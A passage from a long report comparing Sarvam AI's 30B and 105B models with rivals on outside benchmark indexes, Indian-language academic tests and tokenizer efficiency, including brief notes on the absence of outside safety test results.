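The same calculation gives about 80 per cent for the 30B. Both models therefore beat their rivals well beyond the languages Sarvam focused on, if every language counts equally and the judge is reliable in all of them.

That caveat matters most in the smallest languages, where Gemini 3 was probably trained on the least text. The rival models are probably weak in these languages too. If a rival replies to a Santali prompt in Hindi, or in the wrong script, even a poor Santali answer should win. A high win rate in Santali could therefore mean that Sarvam's models write it well, or only that the rivals hardly write it at all. With 220 prompts per language, a native speaker could check this by reading all the answers in a few days.

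## Outside tests of general ability

Sarvam chose and ran the tests it reported in March. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then tested both models on its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and published the results on 2 April 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), the 105B scored 18 and the 30B scored 12, lower than all eight open reasoning models of similar size that the firm compared them with. The scores are for the March weights in reasoning mode.

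### What the index measured

Artificial Analysis was using version 4.0 of the index, introduced in January. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the index's ten benchmarks, which fall into four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmark | What it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Office work, such as documents and spreadsheets |
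| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Technical support for a simulated phone customer |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult jobs on a computer's command line |
| Coding | SciCode | Scientific programming |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers |
| General | AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents |
| General | IFBench | Following exact instructions |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard specialist questions |
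| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Unpublished research-level physics problems |

Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts and grades their answers by the same rules, generally counting only the first attempt at each task. It lets reasoning models write answers up to the maximum length their developers allow.

Artificial Analysis ran every model itself, on benchmarks it had picked before Sarvam's launch. By contrast, a developer making its own comparison table chooses the benchmarks and the competing models, and may copy the competitors' scores from elsewhere, as Sarvam appears to have done.

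Identical test conditions suit some models better than others, though. Mavrin's experiments with GPT-OSS-20B showed that a model can solve far more programming tasks when it has the tools it learned to use in training. The index is also an English-language test, so its scores don't reflect the Sarvam models' abilities in Indian languages.

### The scores

| Around 100 billion parameters | Score | Around 30 billion parameters | Score |
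| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3-30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

Both models improved on the score of 8 for Sarvam-M, the company's adaptation of Mistral Small. The 30B did so with about a tenth of Sarvam-M's active parameters, which is real progress for a small team.

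The 30B uses fewer parameters per token than any of its four rivals, which partly excuses its lower scores. The 105B uses 10.3 billion parameters per token, while the two highest-scoring models in its group, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 4, use about 5 billion and 6.6 billion and so need less computation per token. Artificial Analysis is therefore wrong to excuse the 105B's scores in the same way.

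The index doesn't support Sarvam AI's claim, on the 105B's model card, that the model is "within a narrow margin of frontier models" on reasoning and agentic benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 51 on the same version of the index in January.

The April comparison leaves out two of the models in Sarvam's launch claim, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 27B. Design for Online's *OpenAI*, a web page that credits its figures to Artificial Analysis, listed GPT-OSS-20B at 20.8 in June, just before Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.0 on the 16th. That score is almost nine points above Sarvam 30B's and almost three above Sarvam 105B's. It may understate GPT-OSS-20B's ability, because it seems to come from the low reasoning setting. The page doesn't give the setting, but it lists the model at 61.1 on GPQA Diamond, ten points below the figure in Sarvam's table. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4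 Flash 0420 vs gpt-oss-20b* gives a lower score of 15 for the high setting, but that score comes from version 4.1.1, which uses a different scale.

So Sarvam's claim to match GPT-OSS-20B does not hold on this index. The April results don't include Gemma 27B, so they can't confirm or refute the company's table, in which Sarvam 30B beat that model easily.

### Office work, customer service and the command line

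The 105B did best on agentic work. Its score for that category was 25, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3 at 20. Since each category counts for a quarter of the index, one can work out the average of the other three:

Sarvam 105B: (4 × 18 − 25) / 3 ≈ 16

GLM-4.5-Air: (4 × 23 − 21) / 3 ≈ 24

Outside agentic work, then, the 105B trailed GLM-4.5-Air by about eight points.

Part of its agentic lead came from GDPval-AA. In this test, two models produce a document or spreadsheet from the same request, and a third model picks the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The 105B had a rating of 773 and GLM-4.5-Air 665. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 108 points means the 105B should win about 65 comparisons in 100:

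1 / (1 + 10^(−108/400)) ≈ 0.65

That score is clearly ahead of one rival's, but it was not high for the time. Design for Online gives GPT-OSS-20B, a model a fifth the size of Sarvam 105B, 27.4 on agentic work, which is more than two points higher than the 105B's score.

Terminal-Bench Hard produced the opposite result. Its tasks include modernising a COBOL program, recovering a password and installing Windows XP. The model enters commands and reads the output for up to 100 rounds, and gets credit only if the finished work passes every check. Artificial Analysis ran 44 tasks three times each, for 132 attempts in total, so the percentage scores can be converted into numbers of successful attempts.

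| Model | Score | Successful attempts out of 132 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20.5% | 27 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 9.1% | 12 |
| Sarvam 30B | 2.3% | 3 |
| Sarvam 105B | 1.5% | 2 |

The 30B leads the 105B by a single attempt, which is not a meaningful difference. The gap with GLM-4.5-Air is much too large to be chance. This result matters more than the overall index for a developer who wants a model to work unsupervised on a server.

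### A test that penalises guessing

The 105B scored −60 on AA-Omniscience and the 30B scored −72. The benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions in 42 subjects, from law and medicine to software, and the model has no web search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that they tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. They then calculate:

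score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly right answers and refusals to answer count as zero. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0. Here are four ways a model could answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers everything | 20 | 80 | 0 | −60 |
| Knows less and guesses slightly less | 10 | 70 | 20 | −60 |
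| Knows 20 answers, declines half the rest | 20 | 40 | 40 | −20 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Different mixtures of right, wrong and unanswered questions can therefore produce a score of −60, but only within limits. The 105B got at most 20 per cent of the questions right and at least 60 per cent wrong. Of the answers it gave, at most one in five was right. For the 30B, the limit is about one in seven.

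The questions are meant to be hard, but getting few answers right isn't enough to produce scores this low. In the benchmark's first round, in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly but usually declined to answer the rest. Its score works out at about −6 from the figures that Jackson and colleagues report. Artificial Analysis found that the Sarvam models attempted far more questions, and attributes their negative scores to this.

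The choice of subjects may have put Sarvam at some disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues selected fields partly for their share of American wages, and a model trained with an emphasis on India may have learned other facts. That could explain why the models lacked knowledge, but not why they answered anyway after being told that declining was better.

Training is a likely reason the models guess instead of answering "I don't know". Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, so the model learns to always guess. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Sarvam used checkable answers in its reinforcement learning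 but hasn't disclosed how it scored "I don't know", so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The practical remedy is to give the model documents or a search tool, but a model that doesn't detect gaps in its knowledge may still answer from memory when it should search.

### Why Sarvam's own scores look so much better

Sarvam's benchmark results and the index can both be accurate, even though Sarvam reported 98.6 for the 105B on Math500 and 88.3 on AIME 25, while the model scored 18 on the index. The two sources agree on how Sarvam's models compare with four of the five rivals that appear in both. In Sarvam's table, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.7-Flash each beat the Sarvam model of their size on more benchmarks than they lose, and they also lead it on the index. The exception is GLM-4.5-Air, which loses to the 105B on 13 of Sarvam's 14 benchmarks but leads it by five points on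 the index.

There is good evidence that harder tests account for the low numbers. Version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, all of which are in Sarvam's tables, and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* explains that the best models had nearly mastered them. VentureBeat reports that the change lowered the top scores from 73 to about 50. Sarvam's own results show the same effect, with the 105B scoring only 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, which is part of the index. Harder tests also widen the gaps between models. Sarvam 30B and Qwen3-30B are less than a point apart on Math500, where both get nearly everything right, but ten points apart on the index.

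The choice of tasks can explain why GLM-4.5-Air overtook the 105B, but difficulty can't, because both models took the same tests. Where the two testers measured similar work, they found the same strengths and weaknesses. In Sarvam's table, the 105B lost to GLM-4.5-Air only on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test and the benchmark there most similar to Terminal-Bench Hard, which includes two SWE-bench tasks. The 105B led GLM-4.5-Air on customer service in the same table, which fits its lead on the agentic part of the index.

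Sarvam's tables include no equivalent of AA-Omniscience. The knowledge tests there, such as MMLU, are multiple-choice, so guesses are sometimes right, and wrong answers aren't penalized. The guessing that brought the 105B's AA-Omniscience score down to −60 could have slightly raised its MMLU score.

Different settings may also have affected the results, but the evidence for this is Mavrin's result for GPT-OSS-20B, a different model. The 105B did no better than the 30B on Terminal-Bench Hard, although it is clearly better at fixing bugs in Sarvam's tests. It would help explain this if the Sarvam models work poorly with the software used for Terminal-Bench Hard. Checking that would require running the models on the same tasks with different software.

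The last possibility is that Sarvam tuned its models to familiar benchmarks. Developers can do this without meaning to, by keeping whichever changes raise the scores they watch. The 105B did equally well on maths contests from before and after its knowledge cutoff, which is evidence against memorised answers. But Sarvam trained both models heavily on maths and programming problems that software can mark, and most of its benchmarks take that form. This is normal practice and teaches a real skill, though the skill may not carry over to an afternoon's work on a server. There is no direct evidence that Sarvam trained on test questions, but outsiders can't rule it out.

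### No score on the current index

Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times since April. Version 5, introduced on 27 October, gives 60 per cent of its weight to benchmarks whose questions or answers are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58, and the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

Neither Sarvam model has a score on the current version, 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis shows "No data available" for the 105B. For the 30B, it gives the reason as ["No publicly available API"], meaning no company offers that model as an online service the firm could test.

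The April scores can't replace the missing ones because the tests are now much harder. GPT-OSS-120B had 33 points in April and now has 4 on Artificial Analysis' page for the model, although its weights haven't changed. The March version of the 105B would probably also score close to the bottom of the new scale, where older models are difficult to tell apart.

The November revision of the 105B has no outside score either. 葉 reports that the company's notes to the new weights describe the results as internal, not as an outside audit of the model's work in banks, call centres or government offices.

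### The ranking by country

In its April article, Artificial Analysis put the United States and China ahead of all other countries, both in their models' scores and in how many models they offer. On version 4.0 of the company's index, by January the United States had reached 51 with GPT-5.2 and China had reached 42 with GLM-4.7. France scored at least 27 with Mistral Small 4, and India scored 18 with Sarvam 105B.

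Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (August 2026) also calls Indian AI the world's weakest. It counts 257 models on sale, two of them from India. "Weakest" may be a fair description of the country's position, but in April Sarvam 105B was a point ahead of Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model from the year before. With only two entries, India's rank is also better evidence about one or two companies than about the country's researchers.

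### Outside safety tests

Neither Sarvam model appears to have outside safety results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the most relevant test, the Safety Index, on 1 December. It has results for 56 models, but apparently none from Sarvam.

The Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which gets more weight, with the share of harmless requests that it answers, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The harmful requests concern harms that almost everyone condemns, and one of the five component tests checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, as anyone who downloads Sarvam 105B can, so the lack of an online service for the 30B needn't prevent a test.

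The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, has reports on 78 models, apparently none of them Sarvam's. Among other things, it measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards to obtain help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices rather than testing individual models. Its July edition covers eight companies, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but not Sarvam. Sarvam hasn't published safety scores either, so a bank or ministry that wants to use the models has to test their refusals itself, in each language its users write.

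## Academic tests in Indian languages

Artificial Analysis tested the Sarvam models in English, and Sarvam's own comparison in Indian languages measured which answers a model judge preferred. Two research teams have tested the models in Indian languages, mostly on tasks with right answers. One had models turn questions into database queries, and the other ran ten models on a wide range of benchmarks. Sarvam 105B beat NVIDIA's models of similar size at translation and following instructions, but both Sarvam models trailed Google's Gemma 4, a family of general multilingual models, on most tasks.

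### Turning questions into database queries

*IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can turn an ordinary question into a query in SQL, a programming language for searching databases. The researchers, most of them at BITS Pilani and IIIT Delhi, built 20 databases from Indian public data on subjects such as crops, health and the census. One question asks which districts in Chhattisgarh had a rice yield above 828.55 kilograms per hectare in 1970. To answer it, the model has to link three tables and filter by state, year and yield. A query gets credit only if it returns the same result as the correct query.

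Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the questions from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Hinglish, and native speakers checked the most doubtful translations and a random sample of the rest. The tables keep their English names, as on the government sites that publish the data.

Sarvam 105B was one of four models evaluated on a 500-task version of the test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved and how far its score dropped from English to the average of the five Indian languages, in percentage points and as a share of the English score.

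| | Sarvam 105B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 20.0 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Hindi | 15.0 | 32.0 | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| Bengali | 13.0 | 30.6 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Marathi | 11.0 | 26.6 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Tamil | 13.8 | 29.2 | 44.6 | 49.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 34.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Average of the five | 13.0 | 30.6 | 44.3 | 48.1 |
| Points lost | 7.0 | 18.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
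| Share of English score lost | 35% | 38% | 13% | 11% |

The 105B lost 35 per cent of its English score in Indian languages, close to Gemma's 38 per cent and almost three times GPT-5.6 Luna's 13 per cent. Its loss in points was almost as small as Luna's, but it scored only 20 in English and so had few points to lose. Because the 105B solved only 100 tasks in English, chance could move the 35 per cent figure by ten percentage points or more either way. The difference from Luna is probably real, but the difference from Gemma is too small to mean much.

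Results were similar in Hinglish, which is Hindi mixed with English and written here in Latin letters. The 105B fell from 20.0 in English to 15.8, a loss of 21 per cent. Gemma fell from 49.2 to 43.6, a loss of only 11 per cent, and did far better than it had on Hindi in its own script. Sarvam trained its models on romanized and code-mixed text, but the 105B shows no advantage from that training here.

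The 105B's English score is surprisingly low, given that SQL is code and the model does well on other coding tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model, solved 41.8 per cent of the English tasks in what appears to be the same sample, using the barest prompt in the study. It solved 62.3 per cent in another run without hints. The setup can evidently change a score by 20 points, and Dawar and colleagues don't specify which prompt they gave the 105B.

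A length limit may also have cut its answers short. According to Sarvam AI's documentation, one version of its online service allows 2,048 tokens per answer unless the user asks for more. Reasoning counts towards that limit, so the model can use it up before writing the query. If that happened, the 20 per cent reflects the limit more than the model's ability to write SQL. The limit wouldn't explain why the 105B did worse outside English, unless it reasons at greater length about questions in Indian languages.

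Translation errors explain little of the loss. Based on the native speakers' checks, the researchers estimate that about 5 per cent of the Hindi translations and 13 per cent of the Marathi ones changed the question's meaning. Marathi was also the 105B's worst language. But the researchers estimate that the remaining translation errors changed each language's gap by at most 1.3 points.

Switching from English to another language doesn't fully explain the loss. The researchers translated the 500 tasks into six languages from outside India and gave them to four other models, along with hints about which tables and values to use. The models scored about two points higher in Spanish, French and Italian than in English. In Arabic, Chinese and Korean, they did as well as in English with one prompting method and about two points worse with the other. With the same kinds of hints, they lost 4 to 10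 points in the Indian languages, though on a larger set of tasks. Dawar and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the small amount of Indian-language text in models' training data. Sarvam's training should have reduced that weakness, yet the 105B lost about the same share of its score as Gemma 3.

### A broader suite and its builders

The other study, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026), covers far more tasks. In October, it introduced the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite, which combines benchmarks made for Indian languages, such as MILU, with translations of English ones, such as Math500 and HumanEval. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran ten open-weight models on the suite, including Sarvam 30B and a version of Sarvam 105B.

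Neither builder is neutral. Three of the ten models are NVIDIA's Nemotron models, and NVIDIA also worked with Sarvam on its training. Sarvam's chief executive co-founded AI4Bharat, a research initiative. Still, the paper lists Google's Gemma 4 31B first among the three strongest models overall, followed by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super and Sarvam 105B. NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had the lowest MILU score of the ten.

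The paper calls the larger Sarvam model "sarvam-105b-1026". This can't be the November release, which is numbered 1711, apparently for 17 November. 1026 can't be a day followed by a month, so it more likely means October 2026 or 26 October. Sarvam's documentation names only the 1711 weights. The tested model may have been an unreleased revision or the version that Sarvam's online service was running in October.

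葉 reported that the 105B more than doubled its score on Sarvam's internal measure for Indian languages between February and November. Results for the October version therefore can't confirm or refute Sarvam's claims about the March weights. Differences between that version and the 30B may reflect months of extra training as well as size.

The translated tests themselves contain errors. Language models translated them, and another model approved about 90 per cent of the translations at the first attempt. Native speakers then reviewed a random fifth of the translations that had passed the automatic checks and judged 27 per cent of those invalid. The builders corrected the errors that reviewers found, but the other four-fifths presumably still contain errors at a similar rate. Tamil had the lowest share of valid translations among those reviewed, at 47 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for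 Nepali. The best models still solve over 97 per cent of the translated Math500, so most of the errors there can't have made a problem unsolvable. Errors could affect scores more in tests where the answer depends on the exact wording.

### How the 105B did by type of task

NVIDIA's two Super models are the closest in size to the 105B, with about 120 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B is less than a third the size of the 105B but had the best overall results. All scores below are for the Indian-language versions of the tests.

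| Test | Sarvam 105B (1026) | Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026, contest maths | 94.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| Math500 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 72.5 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 84.4 |
| JEE physics | 66.6 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 90.9 |
| MILU 1.5, exam knowledge | 84.4 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| IndicQuest, knowledge | 51.2 | 56.4 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
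| HumanEval, code | 97.2 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| IndicIFEval, exact instructions | 82.9 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 85.0 |
| WMT24++, translation | 48.0 | 31.4 | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Indic Translation Bench, from English | 81.5 | 7.5 | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Indic Translation Bench, into English | 68.5 | 12.6 | 51.7 | 64.4 |
| Arena Hard, correctness | 3.13 | 2.57 | 3.12 | 3.77 |
| Arena Hard, language quality | 3.34 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 3.96 |

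The 105B's maths skills carry over well into Indian languages. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain its AIME 2026 score, because the exam took place after the knowledge cutoff Sarvam gave for its March models, unless later training included the problems. The test allows four attempts at each problem, which makes it easier than allowing only one. On 12 much harder questions from FrontierMath, the 105B scored 22.2, against 57.6 for Nemotron 3.5 Super and 27.1 for Gemma 4 31B.

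The 105B's weakest results are in science. It trails all three rivals on GPQA Diamond and on the physics, chemistry and maths parts of a JEE test. Sarvam's own JEE test used different questions and included no rival models.

The 105B's advantage over NVIDIA's models appears in tasks that depend on handling the languages well. It follows exact instructions in about 83 per cent of cases, compared with just over 60 per cent for each Super model. These scores come from a repaired version of IndicIFEval. The original had checking programs that failed on Indian scripts, including one that replaced the letter to be counted with a random Latin one. On Arena Hard, where Gemini 3.8 Flash grades answers to open-ended requests, the 105B matches Nemotron 3.5 Super on correctness and writes noticeably better.

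Gemma 4 31B also beats Sarvam 105B on instruction following and Arena Hard. Gemini, which grades Arena Hard, might score another Google model too highly, but that can't explain Gemma's lead on instruction following, code or multiple-choice questions, because programs grade those.

Translation is Sarvam's most encouraging result, but two tests rank the 105B differently against Gemma. WMT24++ uses a score called chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. Gemma leads the 105B by about three points on that test. Indic Translation Bench uses a judge's score, and the 105B leads Gemma by almost 23 points when translating out of English. One possible reason for the difference is that the 105B translates more freely, which can lower chrF but still earn a good score from a judge. It's hard to say which test is closer to a reader's opinion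 without native speakers' ratings of the same translations.

The 105B also came first on three of the four criteria for IndiVibe, Sarvam's own set of prompts. With the same judge, Gemma beat it on every criterion of two other sets of chat prompts, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. The ranking therefore depends on the prompts, and Sarvam's own prompts suit its model better.

### The 30B beside models of its size

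Sarvam 30B was compared with several models that have about 30 billion parameters but use only a few billion per token. One is from Gnani, another Indian startup supported by the IndiaAI Mission.

| Test | Sarvam 30B | Qwen3-30B | Gnani Evon 30B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Gemma 4 26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 | 90.8 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 93.3 |
| Math500 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 81.1 | 97.3 |
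| GPQA Diamond | 59.7 | 58.5 | 64.4 | 62.4 | 79.8 |
| JEE physics | 63.5 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 65.0 | 87.7 |
| MILU 1.5 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| HumanEval | 93.3 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 99.2 |
| IndicIFEval | 45.5 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 53.0 | 83.3 |
| WMT24++ | 16.4 | 40.1 | 43.9 | 23.8 | 49.2 |
| Arena Hard, correctness | 1.94 | 2.32 | 2.42 | 2.44 | 3.67 |
| Arena Hard, language quality | 2.51 | 2.49 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 3.93 |

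Gemma 4 26B outscored Sarvam 30B on every test in the suite that has results for both models, including IndiVibe. Gemma 4 26B is newer than the Gemma 27B in Sarvam's launch claim, and it uses about 4 billion parameters per token, compared with 2.4 billion for Sarvam 30B. Someone choosing a small model for Indian languages in late 2026 would still want to try Gemma first.

Unexpectedly, the 30B leads the other three models in contest maths and code but comes last in translation and in following instructions. On Arena Hard, it scores highest of the four for language quality, though only slightly above Qwen, and lowest for correctness.

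The 30B's translation scores are so low that they probably reflect a fault in the test run. When translating Indian-language conversations into English, it scored 12.2 on a measure similar to chrF, while the other nine models scored between 40.8 and 58.7. A model that answers questions sensibly in these languages should do better. The 30B may have returned its reasoning instead of the translation, or an empty answer. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat attribute the translation gap between the 30B and the 105B to their difference in size, but that is doubtful if the 30B's output was malformed.

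The scores of another model, Muse Glimmer 30B, also suggest problems with the software. The model scored 82.9 on graduate-level science but only 15.2 on JEE chemistry. It seems more likely that the software failed to extract its answers than that its knowledge differed so much between the two subjects.

### Knowledge and the corrected MILU

In Sarvam's own table, the 30B trailed a later version of Qwen3-30B on MILU. It also trailed that model in the October suite, which uses a cleaner version of the test, MILU 1.5. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU and found unfinished sentences, duplicate answer options and questions that referred to missing charts. They removed 3,567 faulty entries and repaired 751 others to produce the new version.

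The cleaning raised the scores of Sarvam 30B and two Gemma models by 1.4 to 1.6 points each, so it had almost no effect on their ranking. Sarvam 30B scored 74.7 on the new version, four points behind Qwen3-30B. This Qwen model appears to be the original release, which is older than the one in Sarvam's table.

The October version of the 105B scored 84.4, almost ten points above the 30B and two above Nemotron 3 Super, but both Gemma 4 models did better. All ten models scored higher on MILU in English than on average in the Indian languages.

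IndicQuest is a set of knowledge questions that the suite includes in both English and Indian languages. It measures how much each model's score drops from English to the Indian languages, again as a share of the English score.

| Model | English | Indian languages | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.4 | 61.8 | 6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.6 | 57.6 | 8% |
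| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 73.9 | 66.4 | 10% |
| Sarvam 105B (1026) | 59.3 | 51.2 | 14% |
| Gnani Evon 30B | 54.7 | 45.0 | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 69.8 | 56.4 | 19% |
| Sarvam 30B | 45.8 | 36.6 | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.1 | 34.2 | 22% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 52.9 | 28.2 | 47% |

Sarvam 105B loses a little less than Nemotron 3 Super, and Sarvam 30B a little less than Qwen3-30B, each an obvious rival of similar size. Muse Glimmer and the two Gemma models lose least, and they also have more knowledge to begin with. The 105B loses much less here than the 35 per cent it loses on database queries. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, and writing a query from a question in Telugu also requires matching Telugu words to English column names.

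### The smaller languages and the lack of a common test

These studies provide little evidence on the smallest scheduled languages. IndicDBBench covers five Indian languages and Hinglish, and the suite's Math500 covers twelve. The IndicParam benchmark focuses on low-resource Indian languages, which have little written material for training. Agarwal and Jain discuss it in their August review of Indian models but give no scores for Sarvam's. Researchers with ties to BharatGen, the consortium that built the rival Param2, created IndicParam, so a comparison of Param2 and the Sarvam models on it would need the same caution as Sarvam's results on IndiVibe.

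For their review, Agarwal and Jain collected published scores and ran no tests of their own. They found that Indian developers had chosen different Indian-language tests. Krutrim, for example, reported a score on BharatBench, while Sarvam used MILU for the 30B and IndiVibe for both models. Of the 12 organisations that the IndiaAI Mission was supporting, only Sarvam had published results across several areas, so its weaknesses are easier to find than those of developers who published nothing.

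The October suite addresses part of that complaint by giving Sarvam and Gnani the same tests. It doesn't yet measure bias or safety, and its builders acknowledge that translated questions can't replace ones written in India about Indian life.

### Whether training for Indian languages pays off

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat give fuller results from NVIDIA's tests of different shares of Indian-language training data. The model averaged 45.5 on four Indian-language benchmarks before the extra training and 63.1 after it with a 10 per cent share. Raising the share to 30 per cent added only 2.5 points. These tests are better evidence of the effect of Indian-language data than comparisons of finished models, which also differ in age, size and much else.

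The effect on English scores was mixed. Scores on one coding benchmark rose by 12 to 14 points, while scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 0.2 to 2.4. No English score fell steadily as the share of Indian-language data grew. At these proportions, then, the data did little harm to English scores, and it's unlikely to be the main reason for the 105B's weakness in science.

Romanized text made a much bigger difference. In a related experiment with Malayalam, a model trained on native-script text solved 30.1 per cent of GSM8K problems written in Latin letters. A model whose training included romanized Malayalam solved 73.1 per cent, nearly ten points more than a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. The two training mixtures differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to support Sarvam's decision to train on native, romanized and code-mixed text. Most of the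 suite's tests use native script, so they may miss some of the benefit of romanized training data.

Training for Indian languages helps. Among models of similar size, the 105B's advantage is clearest in translation, instruction following and writing quality, with no visible advantage in science or database queries. The evidence that language training helped the 30B is weak, because the model leads its nearest rivals mainly in maths and code. Gemma 4's results show that a developer that doesn't specialize in Indian languages can match or exceed one that does on most of these tasks. Sarvam's best remaining claims are in translation, although the tests disagree, and in romanized writing, which few tests cover.

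## Tokenizer, speed and price

Sarvam designed its models to be fluent, fast and cheap in Indian languages. Its tokenizer needs far fewer tokens than most rivals' for scripts such as Odia, but only slightly fewer than OpenAI's for Hindi. At the introductory price Sarvam set in November, the 105B costs about a quarter as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the same Hindi conversation.

### Why some scripts break into pieces

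Computers usually store an English letter as one byte and a character in most Indian scripts as three. To build a tokenizer, software joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" soon join, then "th" and "e", and eventually whole words. If the sample contains hardly any Odia, the bytes of Odia characters never join, and each character takes three tokens.

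*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives an extreme example. Mistral's tokenizer, which Sarvam-M inherited, has 131,072 pieces, none of them from the Odia script. It splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens, while a tokenizer Shravan built for Indian scripts needs 21.

The standard measure is fertility:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

A tokenizer that kept every word whole would have a fertility of 1. In Odia, Shravan measured 18.18 for Sarvam-M and 6.79 for GPT-OSS-120B.

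Fertility is less useful for comparing languages, because one Tamil word can express what takes several words in English. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) instead counted tokens for the same 2,009 sentences in English and in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. They work at Havon AI, which has its own tokenizer but left it out of the comparison. The table converts their ratios into tokens per average sentence.

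| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Odia | Santali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | 26 | 35 | 38 | 48 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o and later | 26 | 41 | 131 | 358 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 | 74 | 147 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 | 27 | 119 | 261 | 240 |
| Mistral Nemo and Sarvam-M | 27 | 49 | 351 | 338 |
| Sarvam 1 | 31 | 35 | 44 | 360 |

Sarvam's tokenizer uses 15 per cent fewer tokens than OpenAI's current one for Hindi, 71 per cent fewer for Odia and 87 per cent fewer for Santali. OpenAI's previous tokenizer used about 126 tokens for the average Hindi sentence, so Sarvam's lead in Hindi, India's most widely spoken language, used to be much larger.

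Both studies used the same collection of sentences, so combining their results gives an estimate of the fertility of Sarvam's tokenizer in Odia. GPT-OSS-120B splits text the same way as GPT-4o, so the estimate is 6.79 × 38/131, or about 2.0 tokens per word. The same method gives 18.2 for Sarvam-M, almost exactly what Shravan measured. Sarvam's tokenizer has a fertility of about 1.2 in English and 1.4 in Hindi.

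Across all 25 combinations, the tokenizer needs from 1.21 times (Bengali) to 2.50 times (Manipuri in Bengali script) as many tokens as it does for English. Every other tokenizer in the study needs more than 2.6 times as many for at least one language. However, the sentences are formal, and the collection leaves out the scheduled languages Bodo, Dogri and Konkani.

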